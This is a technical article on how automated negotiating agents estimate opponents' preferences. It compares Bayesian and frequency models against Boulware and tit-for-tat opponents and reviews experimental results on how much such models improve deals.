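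Chang and Fujita tested four models on recorded sequences of 5,000 offers. They measured the correlation between the estimated and true utilities of all possible deals.

| Opponent | Scalable Bayesian | HardHeaded | CUHKAgent | Chang and Fujita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware (β = 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Linear (β = 1) | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Conceder (β = 10) | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.35 | 0.78 |

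The scalable Bayesian model did no worse against Boulware than against the linear opponent it was designed for, so the misreading in the worked example doesn't always happen. In a domain with many deals, a Boulware agent can make a variety of offers that it ranks near the top, and the values those offers share probably help the model even when it assumes the wrong concession curve.

The three older models failed against the Conceder, and their estimates tended to run opposite to its true preferences. This opponent had no reservation value, and its target had fallen to 0.07 by half time. Most of its offers were therefore worth little to it, and a model that counts how often each value is offered would rate the values in them highly. A real session would usually have ended in a deal long before half time, so these negative scores overstate the risk of such errors in practice.

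Towards the end of the sequence, Chang and Fujita's model improved to 0.78 against Boulware, and CUHKAgent's simpler model reached 0.77. Chang and Fujita think late accuracy matters more against a stubborn opponent, because waiting is often wise. However, Hendrikx found that most models became less accurate as sessions against simple time-dependent agents went on.

A buyer that meets the same supplier again could also choose its assumed curve from experience. To recognise a late conceder, the agent in *ChargingBoul* splits the opponent's offers after each session into an earlier and a later half and counts the different offers in each. If the later half has more, the agent adds 1 to an index and repeats the test on that half alone. It classifies an opponent with an index of 5 or more as Boulware. For the rest, a similar test on the average utility of the offers separates Hardliners from Conceders.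 The agent uses the result to adjust its own concessions in the next session, but a buyer could also use the label to choose a late-conceding curve for its Bayesian model.

### A tit-for-tat supplier answers what it receives

If the buyer keeps sending its ideal contract, a tit-for-tat supplier keeps repeating its own offer. The issue weights estimated by HardHeaded then become more equal, and a Bayesian model with a falling target utility again favours false hypotheses. A buyer that never concedes therefore learns almost nothing about a tit-for-tat supplier's preferences, while a Boulware supplier would reveal something near the deadline.

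How much the buyer learns also depends on which issue it concedes. Suppose it opens with its ideal contract and then raises the price from low to medium. The supplier gains 0.1 and, if it gives up as much utility as it gained, lowers its target to 0.9. That allows only one new offer, with a medium price, slow delivery and a short warranty. If the buyer instead cuts the warranty from long to short, the supplier gains 0.5 and its target falls to 0.5. The supplier can then choose from many more deals, and the buyer learns more from its choices.

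The size of the supplier's response to a buyer's move is evidence of the supplier's preferences, but the frequency models and the standard Bayesian model use only the supplier's offers. A Bayesian model could also use the buyer's moves by replacing the falling line with a tit-for-tat rule. Under each hypothesis, the assumed target would be the supplier's previous target minus what the buyer's last move was worth to the supplier.

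Suppose the buyer has cut the warranty from long to short and the supplier replies with the all-medium contract. With a fixed concession curve, this offer says nothing about the weights, because it is worth 0.5 under every ranking. With the tit-for-tat rule and σ at 0.1, the same offer is informative:

| Warranty's place in the supplier's ranking | Supplier's gain from the buyer's move | Expected target | Probability after the offer |
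|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% |
| second | 0.333 | 0.667 | 20% |
| last | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0.3% |

The supplier made a large concession, so the buyer's move must have been worth a lot to the supplier. This inference depends on the supplier using the rule. A supplier that matches percentages, ignores small gains or copies the move before last would lead the buyer to estimate different weights.

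An agent can also use its own offers as tests, a method described in the survey by Baarslag and colleagues. The agent takes an offer it has received, changes the value of one issue, and sends it back. If the opponent refuses, the agent concludes that the original value was important to the opponent. The test suits an opponent that reacts to each proposal, but a Boulware supplier may refuse early in the session only because the deadline is still far away.

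The accuracy tests described above didn't include a pure tit-for-tat opponent. TheNegotiatorReloaded is the nearest substitute, since it classifies the other side's behaviour and adjusts its rate of concession. The block model's advantage in ranking the issues was smallest against this agent. Comparing two blocks of offers can reveal that the opponent has changed its behaviour, but not whether it was responding to something the buyer sent.

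### Adding what the opponent writes

Agents built on large language models can send messages with their offers, and in these they may directly state preferences that could otherwise only be inferred from the offers. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) adds these messages as evidence to Hindriks and Tykhonov's update.

A language model first reduces each message to a target (an issue, an option, or a comparison between two issues or two options) and a stance, such as "prefer" or "oppose". The method then calculates how likely that target and stance are under each hypothesis. If the message expresses a preference for one issue, the likelihood is that issue's share of the total weight. The agent multiplies this likelihood by the likelihood of the offer and updates the probabilities as before.

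Suppose the supplier writes that the warranty matters to it. If the buyer started from equal probabilities, its estimate of the chance that warranty ranks first rises from 33% to 50%. This is a cautious update, and such a message can't quickly undo a mistake about the concession curve. After the Boulware supplier's first late concession, the buyer was 90% sure that price ranked first, and the warranty message lowers this only to 87%.

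Konishi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated negotiation over building a sports facility. Six parties had 24 rounds to agree on five issues. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six, and another 18 were acceptable to five, including the two with a veto. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Each result is an average over 500 runs.

| Method | All six agree, only the leader estimates | All six agree, everyone estimates | At least five agree, everyone estimates |
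|---|---|---|---|
| Offers and messages, Bayesian | 46% | 62% | 89% |
| Offers only, Bayesian | 45% | 56% | 92% |
| Language model guesses the scores directly | 40% | 32% | 69% |

Without any explicit estimate, all six agreed in 37% of runs and at least five in 76%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the Bayesian model. The messages raised the rate of full agreement by 6 percentage points when everyone used them, and by almost nothing when only the leader did. They slightly reduced the share of runs in which at least five agreed.

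On average, adding messages to the offers lowered the mean squared error of the leader's estimates from 189 to 159. Asking the language model to guess the scores directly did nearly as well, at 163. The effect of adding messages varied widely by party, with the error falling from 324 to 201 for the environmental group but rising from 112 to 159 for the mayor.

The calculation treats a message and the offer that comes with it as independent evidence, though often they aren't. When a supplier lowers its price and explains that price matters little to it, the model counts the same information twice. Konishi and colleagues also assume that messages are broadly truthful. They suggest adding a reliability measure that would give less weight to messages that conflict with the sender's offers, but leave bluffing to later work.

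### Opponents that disguise their preferences

An agent can hide its preferences without stating anything false, most simply by repeating a few offers. A Boulware agent loses nothing by doing this early in the session, because it did not intend to concede yet. Tunali and colleagues note that some agents repeat offers to avoid leaking information. In their tests, HardHeaded's model ranked the issues less accurately against IAmHaggler2011, which repeats itself, than against AgentK, which picks at random from all offers above its target.

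The agent in *ChargingBoul* picks each offer at random from a band around its target utility, partly to explore the possible deals and partly to make its strategy harder to detect. The band is four times as wide at the end of the session as at the start. The randomness obscures the agent's concession curve more than its preferences, since the offers still cluster near the target. A model that compares blocks of offers should handle this randomness better than one that compares each offer with the one before.

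Some agents behave too randomly to fit the models' assumptions. IAMcrazyHaggler, for example, chooses every offer at random. Hendrikx argues that a frequency model handles this well because it ends up rating all the offers about equally, which is correct for this opponent. A Bayesian model assumes steady concession, which this opponent doesn't make, so its estimates get worse as the session goes on.

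An agent could also deliberately mislead the other side. Suppose the supplier alternates between its ideal contract and the same contract with a medium warranty. The second contract is worth only 0.05 to the buyer, so the buyer is unlikely to accept it early. After six offers, HardHeaded's model gives the warranty a weight of 0.13 and price and delivery 0.43 each. The Bayesian model also underestimates the warranty's weight, because a supplier that concedes on the warranty so early appears not to care about it.

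In this contract, though, the deception would hurt the supplier. If the buyer believed it, the buyer would insist on the long warranty and concede on price, but the supplier gains much more from a shorter warranty than from a higher price.

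## Using the estimate to choose offers

A preference model affects the deal only through the offers the agent sends, and the usual way of using one doesn't require it to be very accurate.

### From a target to an offer

Once the agent has set its target utility, it collects the offers that give it about that much and uses its model of the opponent's preferences to score them. It then sends the offer with the highest score or picks at random from the best few. In Baarslag's architecture, a programmer can add this step to an existing agent without changing its concession rule. Eleven of the 21 competition agents that Baarslag separated into components had no preference model, including Agent K, the winner in 2010.

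Suppose the buyer's target is 0.7 and it considers offers worth between 0.70 and 0.75. Three contracts qualify:

| Price, delivery, warranty | Buyer | Supplier | Estimate for supplier | Boulware supplier accepts | Tit-for-tat supplier's next target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium, fast, long | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.21 | never | 0.90 |
| low, slow, long | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.31 | at the deadline | 0.70 |
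| low, medium, short | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.79 | after 87% of the time | 0.35 |

The estimates are those of HardHeaded's frequency model after the six offers in the previous section. They are not accurate, but they put the contracts in the right order, so the buyer sends the one with the short warranty. (A buyer that sent its own favourite of the three would make the same choice, but only by luck. If the range went up to 0.8, its favourite would be low price, medium delivery and medium warranty, which is worth only 0.4 to the supplier.)

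TU Delft, where the Genius platform for testing negotiating agents was developed, publishes example code for this step. The code picks the offer on the list with the highest score. If every score is practically 0, it treats the model as failed and sends a random offer. This check detects a model that produces no useful scores, but not one that gives high scores to the wrong offers. If the model gives every offer the same score above 0, the code returns the first one on the list every turn.

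### How each supplier responds to a better offer

A Boulware supplier with β = 0.2 and a reservation value of 0.3 starts accepting the short-warranty contract at t = 0.87, when its target falls to 0.65. It accepts the contract with a low price, slow delivery and a long warranty only at the deadline, and it never accepts the contract worth 0.1. The supplier rejects all three for the first 87% of the session, so during that time the buyer's choice among them doesn't affect whether it gets a deal.

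After that, the value of a good choice depends on how many turns are left. Suppose the buyer holds its target at 0.7 and picks among the three contracts at random. In a ten-round session, only rounds 9 and 10 come late enough, and there is a 44% chance that the buyer fails to offer the short-warranty contract in either. In a 100-round session, it has 13 chances and fails to offer that contract in about one session in 200. A buyer with plenty of turns and few candidates can therefore do without a model. Random choice helps much less when there are thousands of candidates.

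A tit-for-tat supplier responds straight away. Suppose it opened with a target of 1, the buyer opened with its ideal contract, and the supplier measures the buyer's concessions by how much its own utility rises. If the buyer next offers low price, slow delivery and long warranty, the supplier gains 0.3 and lowers its target to 0.7. If the buyer then switches to the short-warranty contract, the supplier gains another 0.35 and lowers its target to 0.35, so it accepts. The supplier counts the switch as a large concession even though it raised the buyer's own utility by 0.05.

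By the same arithmetic, a careless choice can hurt the buyer. If the buyer switches from low price, slow delivery and long warranty to medium price, fast delivery and long warranty, it still demands 0.70. But the supplier loses 0.2, so the plain tit-for-tat formula raises its target from 0.7 to 0.9. A buyer that picks at random among offers it values equally will keep sending such false signals.

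The two suppliers also differ in when the buyer needs its estimate. The Boulware supplier starts varying its offers after 68% of the negotiation time has passed, and the buyer can learn from them before its own choice of offer begins to matter. With the tit-for-tat supplier, that choice matters from the buyer's second offer, when the buyer has seen only the supplier's opening offer and knows nothing about the weights.

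### Choosing by similarity

Faratin and colleagues proposed a method in their 2002 paper that needs only one offer from the opponent. From the contracts that are worth as much to the agent as its own last proposal, it picks the one most similar to the opponent's latest offer. Their reasoning is that a seller who has just asked for £20 probably prefers £18 to £10. When scores run in a straight line, as in the example contract, the similarity of two contracts is

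similarity = 1 − sum over the issues of (weight × difference in score)

The weights should reflect how much each issue matters to the opponent. If the agent doesn't know, it can make them equal.

Suppose the supplier has just proposed its ideal contract. With equal weights, the three candidates in the table have similarities of 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50, so the buyer again picks the short-warranty contract. The method works here because the supplier's ideal contract scores 0 on every issue, so a contract's similarity to it equals the supplier's utility under the assumed weights. With the true weights, the similarities would be 0.10, 0.30 and 0.65. The method is therefore also a preference model, but it uses guessed weights instead of learned ones and treats the opponent's latest offer as the opponent's ideal.

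The second of these assumptions fails when the opponent makes inefficient offers. If the supplier moves to a high price, slow delivery and a long warranty, the similarities become 0.50, 0.67 and 0.17, and the buyer ranks the best contract last. With the true weights, the similarities would be 0.60, 0.80 and 0.15, so the buyer would still rank it last.

When issues such as price are continuous, an agent can't list every contract worth its target value. Faratin and colleagues' algorithm starts from the opponent's offer and generates random variations, each worth slightly more to the agent. It keeps the variation most similar to the opponent's offer and repeats from there until it reaches the target. The average running time grows only linearly with the number of issues.

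In the worked example, a car dealer has asked £27,000 for a green car in 10 weeks, and the customer has offered £21,000 for a yellow one immediately. The algorithm generates three replies that are worth the same to the dealer: yellow for £28,132 in 5 weeks, red for £26,568 in 12 weeks, and violet for £28,506 in 7 weeks. With 80% of the weight on price, their similarities to the customer's offer are 0.84, 0.83 and 0.75, so the dealer proposes the yellow car. Equal weights would lead to the same choice by a wider margin (0.88, 0.75 and 0.61).

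In single runs with four issues, Faratin and colleagues then tested how much the weights matter. Knowing only the order of the opponent's priorities worked as well as knowing the exact weights. Wrong weights did clearly worse than equal ones, so Faratin and colleagues recommend equal weights until the agent has learned something better. The number of variations searched per step also mattered. With 5 per step over 40 steps, the opponent gained little or even lost. With 100 per step the opponent made real gains, and 200 added nothing significant.

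They also built a "smart" agent that trades off issues at a constant utility and lowers its target, by 0.05, only when the two sides' offers stop getting closer. Two smart agents reached the highest combined utility of any pairing, but they needed 19 of the 20 allowed rounds. A smart agent paired with one that alternated between trade-offs and ordinary concessions finished in 14 rounds, with a combined utility of 1.27.

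*Designing Generic and Efficient Negotiation Strategies* (Tykhonov, 2010) compared similarity against a learned Bayesian model in a tournament. One scenario was a service contract with 810,000 possible deals. The table gives the average utility in each of its two roles, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| How the agent chooses offers | First role | Second role |
|---|---|---|
| At random, above 0.6 | 0.574 (0.056) | 0.519 (0.030) |
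| By its own preferences only | 0.657 (0.079) | 0.657 (0.066) |
| By similarity | 0.726 (0.103) | 0.652 (0.134) |
| With a learned Bayesian model | 0.748 (0.023) | 0.800 (0.044) |

The learned model added only 0.02 in the first role but 0.15 in the second, and its results varied much less. Tykhonov's explanation is that the similarity method can't find efficient offers when the opponent's offers are inefficient, as the random agent's are. In a second-hand car scenario, however, the agent that used only its own preferences did best.

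### Joint utility and the Nash solution

Instead of fixing its own utility and improving the offer for the opponent, an agent can look for the deal that maximises a weighted sum:

λ × own utility + (1 − λ) × opponent's estimated utility

Faratin and colleagues consider joint gains a sensible aim when both agents belong to the same organisation. Baarslag and colleagues also consider them a sensible aim in cooperative settings where the parties may negotiate again.

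In the example contract, equal weights (λ = 0.5) produce a three-way tie. With low price and short warranty, the two utilities add up to 1.4 whether delivery is fast, medium or slow, because delivery matters equally to both sides. A firm that owned both agents would be indifferent among the three deals, but the buyer's utility is 0.9 with fast delivery, 0.75 with medium and 0.6 with slow. Raising λ slightly above 0.5 selects fast delivery, and lowering it slightly selects slow. No value of λ makes the Nash bargaining solution, which has medium delivery, the unique best deal. A small error in the model can also switch the choice between fast and slow delivery, so a weighted sum is a poor guide to how the agents should divide the gains.

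An agent that wants a more balanced division can instead aim for the estimated Nash solution, the deal with the highest product of its own utility and the opponent's estimated utility. The Nice Tit for Tat agent uses that point to measure concessions, but an agent can also propose the deal itself. Finding it requires a more accurate model than ranking a short list does. HardHeaded's estimates ranked the three candidates correctly but identified the wrong deal as the Nash solution. They rate low price, fast delivery and short warranty at about 0.70 for the supplier, which gives a product of 0.63, while the true Nash solution gets only 0.59 under the same estimates. The buyer would therefore aim for a deal that it believed was fair but that was worth 0.9 to itself and 0.5 to the supplier.

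The Nash solution also depends on the supplier's reservation value, which a preference model doesn't estimate. If the supplier has an alternative worth 0.3 and the buyer has none, the solution moves to slow delivery, worth 0.6 to the buyer and 0.8 to the supplier. Faratin and colleagues also object that maximising the product becomes a difficult quadratic problem when there are many continuous issues, each with its own limits. This doesn't apply to 27 deals, because the buyer can calculate every product.

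### Noticing exploitation

Without a preference model, a buyer can't tell a supplier that is getting tougher from one that has conceded on the wrong issue. Tykhonov's mirroring agent uses its preference model to estimate what each move did to both sides, and responds accordingly. Suppose the supplier's previous offer was medium price, slow delivery and short warranty:

| Supplier's new offer | Change for buyer | Change for supplier | Type of move | Change in buyer's target |
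|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, slow, short | +0.3 | −0.1 | concession | −0.3 |
| high, slow, short | −0.3 | +0.1 | selfish | +0.3 |
| high, slow, long | −0.2 | −0.4 | unfortunate | −0.2 |

The agent matches concessions and selfish moves, but it treats an unfortunate move as a mistake and concedes anyway. It then sets its new target and uses the model again to find the best offer for the supplier at that level.

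In the service scenario, mirroring averaged 0.769 in one role and 0.805 in the other, slightly more than the smart agent with the same Bayesian model. Tykhonov's percentage comparison for this scenario shows a much wider gap, which these averages don't support. The benefit was clearer in a scenario with over seven million possible deals, where the model learned poorly. There, mirroring did 20% better than the random agent, while the smart agent did 14% better. Tykhonov attributes this to an agent's ability to match moves in its own utility, however bad its model is.

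Forgiving mistakes can also let an opponent exploit the buyer. Suppose the supplier makes the unfortunate move in the table, then shortens the warranty again, and finally restores the medium price. The buyer's target changes by −0.2, +0.1 and −0.3, a total fall of 0.4, even though the supplier is back where it started. Tykhonov leaves it to later work to determine how far opponents could exploit the agent.

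### When the choice goes wrong

A poor model often does little harm, because every offer on the list already meets the buyer's target. Suppose the buyer wrongly believes that price is the supplier's top priority and gives it half the weight, with a quarter each for delivery and warranty. The buyer still ranks the short-warranty contract first. A mistake about the warranty is more serious. The deceptive supplier in the previous section led HardHeaded's model to give the warranty a weight of only 0.13. The model then rates the contract with a low price, slow delivery and a long warranty at 0.43 and the short-warranty contract at 0.13, so the buyer keeps wrongly sending the long-warranty contract.

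The supplier's refusals don't correct this, because the standard models learn only from the offers the supplier makes. If the supplier accepts on the Boulware schedule, it will accept the buyer's offer at this target only at the last possible moment, if at all. A tit-for-tat supplier responds to the contract once, but its target then stays where it is because repeating the contract brings it no further gain. A buyer with no model would have sent the better contract a third of the time.

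Choosing at random between the two highest-rated offers gives the buyer some protection if its model of the supplier is wrong. In the ten-round session with the Boulware supplier, a buyer that always sends the top-rated offer never misses the short-warranty contract if its model is right, and always misses it if the model is wrong in this way. A buyer that chooses at random between the top two misses it 25% of the time in either case, so sending only the top offer is better if the buyer is more than 75% sure of its model. With 100 rounds, choosing at random has almost no disadvantage. The disadvantage is larger against a tit-for-tat supplier, because switching back to an offer that is worse for the supplier looks like a retreat.

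The model can also make an agent concede more than its target requires. Suppose the buyer has a target of 0.7 but considers every contract worth between 0.6 and 0.8 to it. Eight contracts qualify, and the best for the supplier, with low price, slow delivery and short warranty, is worth only 0.6 to the buyer. A random choice from the eight would average 0.68. An agent that ranks offers by the opponent's utility will tend to pick from the bottom of its own range, so a wide range amounts to an extra concession.

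The tit-for-tat supplier would have accepted the contract worth 0.75 to the buyer just as quickly. The Boulware supplier accepts the more generous contract after 78% of the available time instead of 87%, but even with a discount factor of 0.5, the buyer's discounted utility is 0.35 instead of 0.41. The simplest remedy is to start the range at the target and extend it only upward.

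## What preference learning gains against Boulware opponents

An agent with thousands of turns gains almost nothing from knowing exactly what a Boulware opponent wants. The evidence comes from a large 2012 experiment, reported in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, in which Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues gave the same agents different preference models and measured how much their deals improved.

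### One bidding rule, eight models

The experiment used four time-dependent agents with concession exponents of 0.1, 0.2, 1 and 2. Each agent sent the offer near its target utility that its opponent model rated best for the opponent. Baarslag and colleagues changed only this model between versions of an agent. Six of the models learned from the opponent's offers during the session. As controls, one version of each agent had no model and another was given the opponent's true utility function.

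The agents met eight opponents in seven scenarios, which had between 27 and 188,160 possible deals. Some sessions had a three-minute real-time deadline. Others had a limit on rounds, and the clock stopped while a model was calculating. The 17,920 sessions amount to ten for each combination of agent, model, opponent and scenario.

| Model | Utility, real time | Distance to frontier, real time | Utility, limited rounds |
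|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0.7285 | 0.0007 | 0.7235 |
| HardHeaded frequency | 0.7260 | 0.0017 | 0.7196 |
| Agent X frequency | 0.7257 | 0.0015 | 0.7191 |
| N.A.S.H. frequency | 0.7257 | 0.0018 | 0.7192 |
| IAMhaggler Bayesian | 0.7178 | 0.0069 | 0.7111 |
| Smith frequency | 0.7156 | 0.0068 | 0.7199 |
| None | 0.7125 | 0.0059 | 0.7050 |
| Scalable Bayesian | 0.7077 | 0.0071 | 0.7124 |

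Under a real-time deadline, perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences added 0.0160 to the average utility, and HardHeaded's simple counting model added 0.0135. Baarslag and colleagues had expected no such gain from learning, partly because agents without an opponent model had won earlier competitions.

The two slowest models did worse when their computing time used up negotiation time. The scalable Bayesian model raised utility by 0.0074 when the clock paused while it computed, but lowered utility by 0.0048 when the clock kept running. Smith's model did best of the learned models with limited rounds, but raised utility by only 0.0031 in real time.

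Even without a preference model, the deals were close to the Pareto frontier, so there was little joint gain left to find. They were much further from the Nash bargaining solution, at an average distance of 0.272, and perfect knowledge reduced this only to 0.244. A preference model moves a deal towards the frontier, but the deal's position on the frontier depends mostly on who concedes first.

### Two opponents account for most of the gain

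Results differ greatly between opponents, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the change in the agents' utility in the real-time sessions, compared with having no model.

| Opponent | Perfect knowledge | HardHeaded model | Scalable Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardliner (β = 0) | +0.0085 | +0.0085 | 0.0000 |
| Boulware (β = 0.2) | +0.0015 | +0.0013 | −0.0033 |
| Linear (β = 1) | +0.0008 | −0.0002 | −0.0055 |
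| Conceder (β = 2) | +0.0022 | +0.0019 | −0.0058 |
| Offers every deal in its order of preference | +0.0060 | +0.0060 | −0.0535 |
| Gahboninho | +0.0676 | +0.0515 | +0.0458 |
| HardHeaded | +0.0015 | 0.0000 | −0.0128 |
| IAMcrazyHaggler | +0.0399 | +0.0388 | −0.0036 |

Against the Boulware opponent, perfect knowledge of its preferences raised average utility by 0.0015. In the example contract, the buyer's smallest possible concession lowers its utility by 0.05, over thirty times as much. Even the sign of the gain is uncertain, because Baarslag and colleagues give no margin of error for single opponents, and each figure in the table averages 140 sessions if the sessions were split evenly between the two kinds of deadline.

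They nevertheless conclude that a model helps more against competitive opponents. They reason that a tough opponent accepts fewer deals, so an agent that can't identify those deals is more likely to miss them. They class the Hardliner, the Boulware agent and the three competition agents as competitive. Perfect knowledge gained an average of 0.024 against these five and 0.003 against the other three, which appears to support the claim.

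But the difference comes almost entirely from Gahboninho and IAMcrazyHaggler, which account for 84% of the total gain from perfect knowledge. Against the other three competitive opponents, the average gain was 0.004, barely more than against the cooperative ones.

Baarslag and colleagues noticed that HardHeaded was an exception. They suggest that it already finds efficient offers with its own preference model, leaving less for the other side's model to add, and they limit their claim to "consistently competitive opponents without an opponent model". This doesn't explain the equally small gain against the plain Boulware agent, which has no preference model. A Boulware agent could reasonably be considered not consistently competitive, since it concedes at the end, but then their claim doesn't cover Boulware opponents.

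Against the Hardliner, perfect knowledge and three of the frequency models each gained 0.0085, while both Bayesian models gained nothing. The identical gains suggest that the same few sessions improved. A Hardliner repeats one offer, and a frequency model can learn from the repetition which deals share that offer's terms. A Bayesian model that assumes the opponent's target will fall has more trouble with repeated offers.

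The agent's toughness mattered less than which opponent it faced. With perfect knowledge, the agent gained 0.0180 at β = 0.1 and 0.0144 at β = 2. An agent that concedes slowly has fewer offers to choose from at any moment, so it benefits slightly more from choosing well.

### Why the Boulware gain was so small

One possible explanation is that the agents had enough turns to find good offers without a model. Suppose buyer and supplier both use β = 0.2 and a reservation value of 0.3 in the example contract, and the buyer picks at random from the contracts that meet its target. Between 87.1% and 89.4% of the way through, the Nash bargaining solution is the only contract both would accept. Ten contracts meet the buyer's target in that window, so the buyer has a one in ten chance per turn of proposing the Nash solution. After that, contracts worth only 0.6 to the buyer also become possible.

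| Rounds in the session | Buyer's turns in the window | Chance it proposes the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 24 | 92% |
| 5,000 | 118 | over 99.9% |

A buyer with perfect knowledge would propose it on the first turn in the window, however long the session is. This advantage disappears with 5,000 rounds.

The agents in the 2012 experiment had at least that many. In the sessions with limited rounds, those without a model reached a deal after an average of 2,567 rounds, when 51% of the time had passed, which implies a limit of about 5,000 rounds. The real-time sessions allowed even more. Baarslag and colleagues don't specify how an agent without a model chose from its list, but its offers would have varied as its target fell.

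Having many turns can't be the whole explanation, though, because the agents also had many turns against Gahboninho and IAMcrazyHaggler, where the models helped. The Boulware opponent is probably different because it eventually lowers its demands sharply. If an agent misses a good deal, the opponent will still accept that deal later and will soon accept others too, so the agent loses a little time and makes a small concession. With an opponent that keeps its demands high to the end, the agent may have to find one of a few acceptable deals or get nothing.

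If this is right, models should also gain little against linear and Conceder opponents, whose demands also fall all the way, and more against a Hardliner. The results fit both predictions, but they don't include agreement rates for each opponent, so they can't confirm that missed deals caused the difference.

The perfect-knowledge control had nothing to learn and still gained only 0.0015, so the small gain can't be mainly due to models learning too little from a Boulware opponent's repeated offers. Poor learning may explain why the scalable Bayesian model did worse than no model, but its slow calculations may also be a cause, and Baarslag and colleagues don't break down the limited-round results by opponent.

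### Where there are more bad deals to avoid

Preference models helped more in some scenarios than in others. Baarslag and colleagues compared scenarios by their number of possible deals and by their spread, which is the average distance from a possible deal to the nearest one on the Pareto frontier. A careless choice tends to waste more when the spread is large.

Across the seven scenarios, the gain from perfect knowledge correlated at 0.70 with spread and 0.60 with size. For the four best learned models, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.63. The degree of conflict between the two sides' preferences correlated much more weakly with the gain, at about 0.26 in both cases.

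Baarslag and colleagues report the gain for groups of scenarios, but their groups overlap enough to work out rough figures for most of the individual ones:

| Scenario | Possible deals | Spread | Approximate gain from perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 188,160 | 0.416 | 0.041 |
| Employment contract | 3,125 | 0.267 | 0.036 |
| Grocery | 1,600 | 0.492 | 0.029 |
| The other four | 27 to 15,625 | 0.121 to 0.295 | 0.001 on average |

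Neither a large number of deals nor a larger spread is enough by itself to produce a gain. ADG, one of the four scenarios with almost no gain, has 15,625 deals but a spread of only 0.136, so most of its deals are already fairly efficient. A laptop scenario with 27 deals also gained almost nothing, although its spread is slightly larger than the employment contract's. The example contract also has 27 deals, and its spread is about 0.22, so it resembles the scenarios where a model made little difference.

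These figures average over all eight opponents. Against a Boulware opponent, the gain may exceed the seven-scenario average of 0.0015 in a scenario such as Travel, where random choice is less likely to find a good deal. If there were no gain or loss in the other six scenarios, the gain in Travel would be about 0.01. A larger gain there would require losses in other scenarios.

### Accuracy does not translate directly into utility

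Judging an opponent model by the deals it produces takes many sessions and doesn't separate the model's accuracy from everything else that affects the outcome. In their 2013 follow-up, *Predicting the Performance of Opponent Models in Automated Negotiation*, the same four researchers therefore studied how accuracy relates to performance. Chang and Fujita cite it to support their own measure of accuracy, the correlation between estimated and true utilities.

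That measure can still mislead when the opponent uses a Boulware tactic. In Chang and Fujita's tests against a Boulware agent, the scalable Bayesian model was more accurate than HardHeaded's over the whole session, but in the last 250 of the 5,000 rounds, HardHeaded's model reached a correlation of 0.55 and the Bayesian model 0.49. The later figures are more relevant because a deal with this opponent is likely to come late, and they put the two models in the same order as the 2012 utility results.

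For a linear opponent, HardHeaded's late accuracy was 0.30 and the Bayesian model's was 0.45, yet HardHeaded's model did better in the 2012 sessions. One reason could be that Chang and Fujita gave every model the same offers to process, which removes the disadvantage of slow computation. Another possible reason is that the correlation covers every deal, including thousands that an agent would never propose.

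Against a Boulware opponent, an agent that improves the accuracy of its preference estimate from 0.55 to a perfect 1 can't gain more than the benefit of perfect knowledge, which is close to zero in negotiations with thousands of turns.

### A warning from shorter sessions

More recent evidence shows that a learned model can do real harm when an agent has fewer turns. In *Predicting the Outcome of Ongoing Automated Negotiations*, Florijn, Tijdeman and colleagues (2026) ran 100-round negotiations over party plans, with 3,072 possible deals. They chose strongly conflicting pairs of preferences. The agents conceded along time-dependent curves ranging from Conceder to steep Boulware, with β between 0.125 and 2 and a minimum utility between 0.5 and 0.7.

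| What the agents assumed about each other's preferences | Sessions without a deal |
|---|---|
| The exact opposite of their own | 33% |
| HardHeaded's learned model | 53% |
| CUHKAgent's learned model | 64% |
| Partial but accurate information, weaker version | 26% |
| Partial but accurate information, stronger version | 14% |

In the last two rows, the agents used a simulated model that ruled out offers whose value to the opponent fell below a threshold that rose over time. Accurate information therefore prevented many failures, while the two learned models caused more of them. Florijn and colleagues suspect that the learned models didn't work properly.

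Their experiment differs from the 2012 one in that it covers a single scenario, pairs agents that both use a model, and doesn't report separate results for Boulware opponents. Its main purpose was to predict outcomes, and the failure rates were a side result. But it shows how much the number of turns could matter. If an agent's utility were only 0.1 lower after a failed session than after a deal, 20 more failures in every 100 sessions would lower its average utility by 0.02, more than the best learned model gained in 2012.

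An agent that always sends the offer its model ranks highest may also repeat a mistake through much of a short session. Agents that assume opposite preferences have no useful information about trade-offs, but they may avoid this problem because their offers change with their target. Florijn and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Knowing when the opponent will concede

A preference model doesn't predict when a Boulware opponent will concede or where it will stop. Knowing its timing and limit can help the agent far more than knowing what it wants.

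A Boulware supplier's concessions depend only on time, so it will later accept any contract it would accept now. If deals keep their value, the buyer loses nothing by waiting, as long as it still gets a turn before the deadline. Its best reply is to wait until the supplier's demands stop falling and then propose the contract it likes best among those the supplier will accept.

For a supplier with β = 0.2 and a reservation value of 0.3, the buyer's best options improve as follows. The last column applies a discount factor of 0.5.

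| Contract | Supplier accepts it after | Buyer's utility | Buyer's discounted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium price, slow delivery, short warranty | 68% of the time | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| low price, slow delivery, short warranty | 78% | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| low price, medium delivery, short warranty | 87% | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| low price, fast delivery, short warranty | 93% | 0.90 | 0.47 |

The buyer gains 0.15 by waiting from 87% to 93% of the session. Waiting is worthwhile even with the discount because the supplier concedes so much so quickly. The buyer gains nothing by waiting longer, since its next better contract is worth only 0.25 to the supplier, below the supplier's reservation value.

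With several turns left after that point, the buyer doesn't need a preference model either, because it can propose contracts in its own order of preference and the supplier will accept the third. With only one turn left, it needs to know both how far the supplier has conceded and which contracts meet the supplier's demand. A preference model is therefore most useful against a Boulware opponent when the agent has very few turns in the final phase.

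The value of timing is even clearer in a negotiation over price alone, where a preference model doesn't help. Two Boulware agents with β = 0.2 would split the range equally. If the buyer instead makes no concessions and accepts the seller's offer with 1% of the time left, the buyer gets 95% of the range.

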